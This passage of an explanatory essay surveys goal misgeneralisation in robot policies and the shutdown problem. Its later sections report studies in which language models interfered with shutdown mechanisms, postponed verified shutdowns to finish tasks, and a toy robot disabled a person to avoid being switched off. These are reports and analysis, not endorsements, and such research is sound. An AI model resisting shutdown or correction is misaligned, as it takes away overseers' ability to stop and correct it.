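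The researchers accept much of this. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a type of generalisation failure, and Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when it had no way to tell the coin from the end of the level. The two kinds of failure can also share a cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines agents that propose targets and then estimate whether they can reach them, and argues that correcting mistaken estimates reduces both incompetence and the pursuit of bad targets.

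The two failures share a remedy, but they lead to different predictions. For example, four people might be standing outside a house, with the addressee furthest from the door. If the medicine robot cannot handle the unfamiliar scene, its parcels should be spread among all four people or reach nobody. If its goal is to deliver to the nearest person, nearly all the parcels will go to that person, and when somebody else steps closer, the parcels will go to them instead. Covering the photograph on the label is a further test, like making the coin invisible. If the robot's choices stay the same, it was not using the photograph.

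Koch and colleagues ran a version of the first test in a small grid, on paths they scripted to imitate each failure. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered after its starting point moved. They admit that the method quickly becomes unworkable in large environments, which include city streets.

Brown and Young's agents offer stronger evidence because training produced their behaviour. The researchers used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in pairs they had left out. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Nothing in training had rewarded consistent choices between those objects. If the agents had broken down outside training, their choices in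 some pairs would not have predicted their choices in others so well.

Another way to tell a robot with the wrong goal from an incompetent one is to measure how much retraining it needs, since it only has to redirect a skill it already has, while the incompetent robot has to learn the skill. Armstrong and colleagues' method produced two candidate rewards for CoinRun, a person picked the right one from a pair of images, and the agent then trained for 100,000 steps, a two-thousandth of its original training. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%, and turned back for coins it would have left behind. The method is proprietary, and Armstrong and one of his four co-authors work for the company Aligned AI, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, such a fast gain suggests that the agent already had much of the ability.

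The sceptic has a stronger case for doubting that we know what the wrong goal is. Most people who watch the CoinRun agent would say its goal is to reach the wall at the end. Koch and colleagues made that wall passable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward during training gave its highest values just before the wall. "Reach the wall" described that part, but "go right" better described the part that chose the movements. Similarly, "the person nearest the door" is only a guess about the medicine robot's goal until somebody tests the robot in a house with two doors.

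## Wrong goals in robots trained from demonstrations

Most of the agents known to have learned a wrong goal were trained by reinforcement learning in games and small simulated worlds. Vision-language-action models instead learn mainly by imitating human demonstrations. When such a model does the wrong thing, it may have learned a wrong goal from good demonstrations, or it may have learned the right goal but perform the task badly.

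A robot's failure can count as evidence of goal misgeneralisation, rather than clumsiness, if its movement was competent and consistently served some other goal that an observer can name. A robot that drops the cup somebody asked for is clumsy, but one that neatly lifts the teapot every time somebody asks for the cup meets both conditions. Shah and colleagues' broader definition also requires that the robot could easily learn to do the intended task.

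### The brake light on the dashboard

In imitation learning, any cue that predicts the person's action helps the network to match it, even if the cue has nothing to do with why the person acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings very well but drives worse than the second network, which has less information. On the road, no human presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

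*Causal confusion* means mistaking something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action for its cause. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced it by showing policies their own previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of an Atari game. In Pong, the policy with the number predicted the expert's moves better than one without it, but played worse. They also cite another team's driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but drove little more than half as far. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

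These results fail the second question. "Brake when the light is on" links an input to a response and leads to no particular outcome, so Orseau and colleagues' calculation would probably classify it as a device. The same is true of a policy that keeps repeating its last action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes as a widespread form of causal confusion. Causal confusion can still produce a wrong goal if the misleading cue triggers a whole skilled task instead of a single action.

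### When the camera angle gives away the task

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 datasets from the Open X-Embodiment collection, a selection used to train several robot models. Different teams recorded these independently, in their own rooms, with their own cameras and tasks, and the datasets hardly overlap. The background or camera angle can therefore reveal which dataset a scene belongs to, and so which tasks are likely. A network can rely on these cues and neglect the instruction, which Xing and colleagues call *shortcut learning*.

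They calculate how strong the misleading link can be. Take two equally large datasets that have no instructions and no camera angles in common, and suppose that within each dataset every instruction appears equally often from every angle. The strength of the link between angle and instruction, which statisticians call normalised mutual information, is then

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the variety within the two datasets, in bits, added up over instructions and angles. A choice between two equally common options is one bit. If each dataset has only one instruction and one angle, C is 0 and the strength is 1, so the angle gives the instruction away completely. With four instructions and four angles in each dataset, C is 8 and the strength falls to a third.

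More variety in camera angles helps only if the angle remains independent of the task. In one simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. A small model's success on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero.

They also report that three models trained on the collection took the shortcut in a simulator. When told to "put the spoon on the towel", all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different dataset. The robots carried out a recognisable task, but not the one in the instruction, so this case passes both questions.

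A test on a physical robot gave a less uniform result. The researchers *fine-tuned* π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, by continuing its training on a small set of new demonstrations. These showed one task from camera A and another from camera B. When the researchers then asked for the second task from camera A, the robot tended to do the first, though not always. It succeeded in 20% of the new combinations of task and camera, and its shortcut score, a human rating of how far it did the wrong task, was 0.6. Demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, reduced the score to 0 and raised success to 75%.

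### Asking for the tomato sauce

Many of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations of the tasks, and the best models then complete well over 90% of the tasks. A model can score this well without using the instruction, because the scene often reveals which task to do.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their instructions by leaving the instruction blank. On one group of tasks, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a model derived from the open-source OpenVLA, hardly changed. They then changed the instruction to name a different object in the scene, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and in the runs they examined, the models still tended to go for the original object.

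Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, counted how often this happens. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks that a robot could do in familiar scenes but that were rarely or never demonstrated there. They recorded whether the robot completed the new task or the old one.

| Model | Old task completed, usual instruction | Old task completed, no instruction | New task completed, new instruction | Old task completed, new instruction |
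|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

This case passes the test most clearly because a robot has to reach, grip, carry and release objects correctly to complete the old task. Clumsiness therefore cannot explain the results in the last column.

In one group of LIBERO tasks, the scene is always the same and only the instruction changes. Without an instruction, the models' success rate on these tasks fell to about 10% or less. The models had learned to use the instruction where nothing else predicted the task, but relied on it much less where the scene predicted it, similar to how the CoinRun agent ignored the coin.

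Fang, Feng and colleagues also checked whether the robots could do the new tasks, by removing the old task's object from some scenes and repeating the new instructions. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so in many of its failures it could have followed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's rate rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%. It clearly pursues the wrong task, but it may not meet Shah and colleagues' requirement that it could easily do the right one.

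### A goal or a replayed movement?

A robot that carries on with the old task might only be replaying the arm movement that goes with a familiar image. Fei and colleagues found some support for this. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but succeeded far less often when the target object was in a new place, which suggests that they had memorised positions. If a robot has learned only positions, moving the soup a short distance would make it fail, and saying that it has the goal of fetching soup would overstate what it learned.

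Trials on a physical arm are evidence against the robot simply replaying its demonstrations. Fang, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one demonstration of each alternative, then varied the objects' positions at random. In one scene, the robot failed in five of ten attempts to pick up a cube it had not seen in fine-tuning, and in four of those failures it fell back on familiar behaviour. In another scene, with three identical cups, its gripper touched the correct cup in only two of ten trials when the instruction was for the left one and three of ten when it was for the right. These rates are rough because there were so few trials.

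Two demonstrations of putting the cup in the basket raised π0.5's successes from none to eight in ten attempts. For the left-hand cup, two demonstrations raised successes only from none to four. The basket result fits a robot that already had most of the skill but was applying it to the wrong task. If the robot still does what is usually done in the scene when the objects move, it has a goal, though a narrow one, and is not just repeating a fixed movement.

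### Choosing the object and handling it

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, measure choice and skill separately. For each stage of a task, such as grasping, they write

P(success) = P(reaches the right object) × P(success, given that it got there)

and call the two factors *binding* and *competence*. Suppose a robot reaches the right object 40% of the time and then succeeds 95% of the time. Its overall success rate is 38%. Perfect handling would raise this to only 40%, whereas perfect choice would raise it to 95%.

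The researchers tested models on new combinations of familiar elements, such as a known object with a different destination, and on some objects the models had never handled. π0.5 completed 94.0% of its original simulated tasks but only 39.0% of the altered ones. In eight of the altered tasks, they moved the gripper to a suitable position near the right object and let the unchanged policy take over. The policy's grasp success rate rose from 64.5% to 95.8%.

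Tests on a physical arm gave a similar result. After fine-tuning on 250 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 43 of 50 trials on trained tasks but in only 15 of 100 on altered ones. When a program guided the arm to the right object or destination, it succeeded in 90 of the 100. The program also limited some movements after the policy took over, which accounts for part of the improvement. But the policy still supplied much of the skill. In simulation, success fell from 94.5% to 38.1% when the researchers replaced the policy's actions after the handover with a simple "descend and close" command.

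The answer to the first question is therefore yes, but the answer to the second is only partly yes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues show runs in which the robot acted on the object or destination it was used to, but in their main figures they report successes, not completed wrong tasks. The grasp rate without help was 64.5%, so the robot took hold of the right object in many of those runs, and some of the failures must have come later, for example at the destination.

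### Reaching the carrot and failing to pick it up

An earlier study, *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025), suggests that many failures come from clumsiness. It tested several models on 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, more complicated wording or distracting clutter. It counted a robot's *intention* as correct if the gripper came close to the right object at any moment. A fine-tuned π0 met that criterion in 84.5% of runs, but grasped the object in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%.

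About 70 runs in 100 failed. Because a robot must reach the object before it can complete such a task, we can infer that the gripper had already reached the right object in about 54 of those 70. Most of the failures therefore came from carrying out the task rather than from choosing what to pick up. In some cases, changing only the destination shifted the rate of successful grasps by up to 40%, although picking up a carrot should take the same skill wherever it is going. These failures don't count as evidence of a wrong goal, because the movement wasn't competent.

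However, this measure of intention is lenient. It counts a robot as correct if its gripper passes near the carrot on the way to something else, or if it picks up the carrot and takes it to the wrong place. The basic scenes also contained only the object to pick up and its destination, so a robot with the wrong goal had little else to reach for.

The models did much worse when a misleading object appeared together with an indirect request. One task asked for the rabbit's favourite vegetable, meaning the carrot, with a toy rabbit on the table. Across tasks of this kind, the fine-tuned π0 reached the right object in 38.9% of runs. In the carrot task, attempts on a wrong object rose sharply, although they had stayed near zero when either the toy or the indirect wording appeared alone. The robot may have been heading for whatever object the request named, but the result cannot confirm this because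 the researchers counted any wrong object that moved, which could include one knocked by accident.

The two studies led by researchers named Fang are compatible. *From Intention to Execution* mostly gave robots a hard version of the right task, while LIBERO-CF gave them the opportunity to do a familiar but wrong one. In LIBERO-CF, π0 touched the right object in 70.9% of runs in one group of tasks and 6.0% in another, so the same model can look clumsy or misdirected depending on the scene.

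### What success rates leave open

Many published tests report only how often the robot succeeded. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, reworded simple instructions. The new wordings for a task of picking up a can included "grasp the can" and "get the can", and π0's success rate fell from 84.3% to 42.2%. The robot may have missed the can or reached for something else, but the success rate doesn't show which. The wording evidently affected its behaviour, so the robot was not ignoring language altogether.

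The cause of the largest drops in success that Fei and colleagues measured is also unclear. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when they moved the camera, and to 6.6% when they changed the arm's starting position. Clumsiness is the more likely explanation, because an arm that misjudges where things are will miss them, but a wrong goal can't be ruled out from these rates alone.

Newer models do better on the same benchmark. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model succeeded in 80.03% of 10,030 altered tasks and in 83.86% of those with changed wording. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, 91.2% with changed wording and 96.2% with a changed starting position. Robots have become less clumsy in these tests, but the wording scores do not show that they follow instructions. A reworded request still asks for the same task, so a robot that ignores the words and does its usual task will pass.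 *RoboSeed* warns that its comparison does not show that the model understands every change in language.

*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how well researchers support such claims by auditing 105 papers on robots and simulated agents that use language. In 97, the researchers had altered the part language was supposed to play and reported an effect on behaviour. In 85, a matched comparison separated language's claimed contribution from the main alternative explanation. Controls are therefore common, but each supports only a specific claim. Guo and colleagues stress that task success measures the whole system, and that better vision or more data may explain an improvement credited to language. The same caution applies to failures, because a failed task does not by itself show that the robot ignored the instruction. The two questions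 don't apply to the audit itself, since it tests papers and not robots.

### From simulated tabletops to robots in service

Current robot models show goal misgeneralisation, most clearly when they were trained mostly on one task in a scene and someone then asks them to do a different task there. They are also clumsy, and in unfamiliar conditions clumsiness may cause more failures than wrong goals do. None of these experiments shows how often either problem occurs in deployed robots.

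These percentages will not carry over to workplaces. LIBERO-CF uses scenes chosen to make the instruction conflict with an old habit, and in a workplace that conflict might arise every hour or once a year. Guo and colleagues point out that checks against a simulator's data cannot establish real-world robustness. The physical experiments used single arms on tables, with at most a few hundred trials, and Xing and colleagues say their own experiments may not capture every way a robot can fail.

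The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how people collect demonstrations. Fang, Zhang and colleagues argue that practical use requires fine-tuning on demonstrations from the particular setting. A business will naturally record the job it needs done most. Suppose a care home trains an arm to fetch one resident's tablets from a shelf and later asks it for the bottle next to them. In a similar situation, π0.5 carried on with its old task. If the arm did the same and fetched the tablets, it could poison someone.

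Better general training may not prevent robots from learning wrong goals. Xing and colleagues note that the developers of π0.5 largely avoided the fragmented Open X-Embodiment data and carefully controlled what varied in their own data. Yet after fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5 completed the old task in 60.9% of the LIBERO-CF runs. A company that buys a well-trained model could therefore introduce a wrong goal by fine-tuning the model on its own narrow set of demonstrations.

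Nearly all these tests involve an arm that moves objects on a table, so there is less evidence about other kinds of robot. The driving results predate today's models and show causal confusion without a clear alternative goal. Self-driving cars, drones and walking robots could learn similar shortcuts, but these experiments do not establish that they have.

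## Why an obedient robot may resist being stopped

A robot can resist shutdown even if it has learned exactly the goal its designers intended. A pharmacy's delivery robot can't deliver a parcel while it is off. Anything that keeps it running therefore helps it deliver, which makes staying on an instrumental goal.

Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave a shorter version of the argument, in which a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on because it plays no chess when it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell (2016) also criticises people who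 say we can just switch off a superintelligent machine, because this assumes the machine would never think of that.

Bostrom (2012) generalized the point in *The Superintelligent Will*. His thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that many different final goals call for some of the same means. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow gives self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources and keeping one's present desires as examples. The last matters for safety because a robot might resist a correction to its goal for the same reason it resists shutdown.

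### Which robots the argument applies to

A robot may resist being stopped if it plans ahead, predicts that its task will remain undone if it is shut down, and gives the task more weight than an order to stop. To do any harm, it also needs some means of interfering with the shutdown. Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem* that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, probably doesn't represent its own shutdown and can't prevent people from shutting it down. MuZero's goals therefore make no difference to whether it resists.

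Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) challenges the second premise, arguing that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search through chess moves, so more computing power would never lead it to protect its power cable. This is a good reply to Omohundro's example if the chess robot is only a chess program with an arm, but it doesn't apply to a robot whose search includes its physical surroundings.

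None of the premises hold for a welding arm that repeats a recorded movement. The path planner in a delivery robot or a robotaxi usually plans only a few seconds ahead, and it predicts the positions of cars and pushchairs but not whether the robot will be switched off.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may not plan at all, yet training can still teach it to avoid being switched off. Suppose simulated people sometimes switch the robot off, which ends the attempt and any further reward. If the robot can dodge them, attempts in which it does so last longer and score higher, so training makes dodging more likely. The policy doesn't learn to dodge if nobody in the simulator ever reaches for the switch.

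The argument that an obedient robot may resist being stopped applies best to robots that use a language model to plan. The model can write plans with many steps, and its training text describes off switches and what they do. Whether the task outweighs an order to stop depends on the model's training and instructions. Few such robots are in ordinary use, and a physical switch that cuts power to the motors would stop them regardless of the plan.

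### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot in their model is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the person in charge, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the person but isn't sure whether the action would.

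Say that a delivery robot is considering a short cut across a building site. The short cut is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and a robot that is off is worth 0. The expected values are

acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

switching itself off: 0

deferring to a person who always judges correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is better by 6 points because the person stops the robot in exactly the cases that would have lost 20 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible.

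Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the short cut is good or bad, deferring is worth

7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e

This equals 1 when e is 6/13, so the robot does better by acting at once when the error rate is above about 46%. At 50%, the person's answer is as random as a coin toss, so the robot learns nothing from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch pressed at random to a lightning strike, which also stops a robot without telling it anything about its plan.

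A constant error rate is a simplification, since people tend to take more care when more is at stake. The paper's own formula for the chance that the person allows an action worth u is

1 / (1 + exp(−u/β))

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β at 10, the person wrongly stops a good short cut 27% of the time but lets a bad one through only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 4.4, still well above 1.

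### What certainty does to the robot

Now suppose the robot is certain the short cut is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 10, and deferring to a person who wrongly forbids the short cut with probability e is worth 10(1 − e). By the robot's calculation, asking gains nothing if the person never errs and makes the expected result worse if the person sometimes does. If the owner reaches for the switch, a less certain robot would treat that as evidence of a problem with the plan, but this one can only treat it as the owner's mistake. The robot's calculation is the same even if its belief is wrong and the site is full of open trenches.

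Near-certainty has almost the same effect. A robot that is 99% sure of the +10 should defer only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

Most robots are built as if their objective were certain. A planner applies its cost function as given and cannot account for the possibility that the weights might be wrong. The game supports designing robots that are uncertain about what people want and that treat a person's attempt to switch them off as evidence about it. However, a robot with too much uncertainty asks about everything and gets little done, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to it.

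The game is also limited because the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could find out about the trenches some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, look for itself and then decide, as the paper acknowledges. Later work has put the game into more standard forms. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) handles the robot's uncertainty by treating the action's value as random, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the exchange between robot and person as a signalling game.

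A more serious problem is that the argument assumes the robot is trying to benefit the person. The pharmacist's wishes play no part in the goal of the medicine robot that learned to serve whoever stands nearest the door. It is not trying to work out what she wants, so it has no reason to stop when she reaches for the switch.

### The shutdown problem

Thornley drops that assumption. His *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Each requirement is easy to meet on its own, but Thornley proves three theorems about why they are hard to meet together. When he writes that an agent "prefers" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

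According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The proof depends on six conditions, so an engineer who wants a safe agent has to make at least one of them false.

The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have a preference between an early shutdown and a late one. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts, but the argument also applies to a robot that delivers parcels. Suppose someone switches the robot off either early or late, after it has delivered between zero and five parcels. For either shutdown time, it prefers more parcels to fewer. If it were indifferent between three parcels with an early shutdown and four with a late one, it would prefer four with an early shutdown to four with a late one, because it prefers four early to three early.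 Of the 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one, the robot can lack a preference in at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has some reason to hurry or delay the shutdown.

The third theorem concerns how much a robot will sacrifice to prevent its own shutdown. A useful robot would rather deliver 101 parcels tomorrow than 50 today. Given some mild assumptions, it would also give up all 50 of today's deliveries if it had to do so to prevent a shutdown tonight and deliver the 101 tomorrow. The more patient the robot is, the more it will sacrifice, but making it less patient also makes it less useful.

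Thornley considers several ways out. Designers could correct the robot's scores so that pressing the button always leaves it exactly as well off as not pressing it, but earlier researchers found that such agents still can't be stopped safely in various respects. Designers could also make the robot impatient and accept that it does less. Or they could penalise it during training for interfering with the button. But the robot may learn to avoid only the kinds of interference its trainers thought of, a problem similar to goal misgeneralisation. Its aversion to interfering might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Thornley is exploring agents with gaps in their preferences, which neither prefer a long run to a short one nor count the two as equal. He finds no condition that designers could clearly remove while keeping the agent both useful and easy to stop, though he describes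 his search as cursory.

These results apply to agents that have orderly preferences and predict at least one step ahead, including what happens with the button, so they do not describe a warehouse vehicle that has no representation of its stop button.

### Does a machine need a drive to dominate?

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Orangutans, for example, are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun reasoned that animals evolved survival instincts because those instincts helped them reproduce. AI systems did not evolve, so they have no such instinct unless someone builds it in.

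In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell describes a toy model in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is 1 in 100, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, however small the chance of a shutdown, even though the model gives the robot no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

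Zador replied that attacking people is seldom the best plan, because they retaliate. Russell had claimed it was the best plan only in the model as he defined it, but the reply does show how much his result depends on there being no penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty is more than 0.01, the robot leaves the person alone. LeCun's main reply was that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective, much as they put brakes in cars, and would add new terms when they noticed a problem. These terms would also act as penalties, and in the toy model a penalty of 0.02 is enough. But if the chance of a shutdown were one in two, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5, so one that works when a shutdown is unlikely may fail when people have good reason to reach for the switch.

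LeCun also said that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but a delivery robot always has another parcel to deliver. As an example of correcting an objective, he pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell took the same case as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving such problems, but Russell was not.

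Russell is right that a machine can resist a shutdown without any drive to dominate. But his model doesn't show that real robots will resist, and LeCun's safeguards may well be enough for a pavement robot with only a few ways to interfere with a shutdown. They are less convincing for a planner with many tools, because the designers would have to foresee every way it could use them.

### What language models do when told to stop

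The most direct evidence from a robot is in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. A language model steering a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers an explanation for similar behaviour that Palisade had found in software. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it was told that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown before it could submit its answers. It requested one immediately in only 7% of runs. The test was strict, counting even a brief look around or an attempt to submit answers early as non-compliance. When the researchers told the model beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84% of runs, and when they added that this instruction took priority over all others, it complied in all 1,000.

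The researchers concluded that the model had two conflicting instructions and no way to rank them. If it valued survival for its own sake, it should have resisted harder when told it would be wiped and replaced, but it still complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. Google DeepMind calls the original behaviour an accident risk, not a sign that the model has its own agenda, and warns that the clearer wording might not work in other settings.

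One reader objected in a comment on the post that this is just what instrumental convergence predicts. In the reader's view, the model saw that shutdown would stop it from finishing and acted accordingly, and a clear order outweighed that reasoning but did not show that it was absent. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow form, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general tendency acquired in training, and said the narrow form could explain the results by itself. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Russell's coffee robot is an example of the narrow form, which is enough to make a delivery robot hard to stop halfway down a street.

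Clear instructions have not always prevented models from resisting shutdown. In more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, Palisade's researchers later found that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*). Models also obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing text where a manufacturer would naturally put it, than when it was in the user's message. Google DeepMind had tried Palisade's clarified prompts from an earlier follow-up and found them less effective than its own. Whichever explanation is right, a safeguard that depends this much on phrasing is fragile.

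In all these tests, a model may reasonably doubt whether a message telling it to stop is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026) addressed this by letting models check a signature. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of half-finished programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on three sets of tasks. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the highest rate, and includes a smaller test in which the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or query result that the model read while it worked.

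| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check available | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

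Without the check, the models that most often obeyed real requests to stop also tended to be the easiest to stop with fake ones. A robot on a pavement that stops for anyone who tells it to has the same problem, because a thief can stop it too. With the check, most models did well, and Fable 5 went from ignoring almost a quarter of the requests to ignoring none.

The model sometimes still refused after confirming the signature. These refusals made up 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in recorded sessions with real developers, but less than 1% of all responses in those sessions. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

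All this evidence comes from programming, not robots. The tasks also came from instructions, so the rates don't cover goals that a model picked up in training. Biyani and colleagues tested only whether models stop when asked, so a model that persuaded its operator never to ask would have passed.

### Rebellion or a conflict between orders?

Under the four sorting questions, nearly all of this conduct counts as harm, or potential harm, from an unintended goal. The software worked as built, and the models competently pursued the goal of finishing their tasks. Their developers wanted the tasks finished, but not if that meant ignoring an order to stop.

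Whether any of it is rebellion depends on the last question, whether the model defied an authority it recognised because their aims conflicted. In the Google DeepMind tests, the shutdown did conflict with the task, since every model complied every time when the shutdown came after the answers were in. But the same user had set the maths problems and ordered the shutdown, and the models obeyed once the user said which came first, which is hard to reconcile with rebellion. A model that carried on because it doubted an unsigned request had not defied a recognised authority either. The published counts for the robot dog don't establish whether the model accepted the person at the button as an authority.

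The refusals after a confirmed signature come closest to rebellion. The model had checked who was giving the order, and in some cases it gave the unfinished task as its reason for not stopping. But people had assigned that task too, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason does not establish its actual motive. To call such a refusal rebellion, an investigator would have to show that the model pursued the task as its own goal after its operator had clearly withdrawn it.

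## Deployed robots that did harm while working as programmed

Accident investigations show better than simulations whether unintended goals hurt people in ordinary use, because investigators can read a company's logs and question its engineers. Three American cases involving self-driving cars are documented well enough to establish what the designers specified, which situation they left out, what the car did, whom it hurt and what the company changed.

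In all three cases, the software also misjudged something around the car, so investigators have to separate perception errors from specification failures. They can first ask whether the harm would have been avoided if the software had followed the same rules but perceived the scene correctly. If so, the perception error contributed to the harm. They can then ask whether better rules would have prevented the harm despite that error, in which case the rules contributed too.

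### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs. The details here come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

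Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and past positions. It generally projected a vehicle or bicycle along its lane and treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, although it could project a person's path from their speed if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. The software discarded an object's past positions each time the label changed.

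A separate rule covered emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a crash would take very hard or abrupt braking. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second so that it could verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator in the driving seat could take over. If, after that second, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the crash, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms would otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

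The logs record how the software labelled the woman and her bicycle.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
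| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the alarm sounds |

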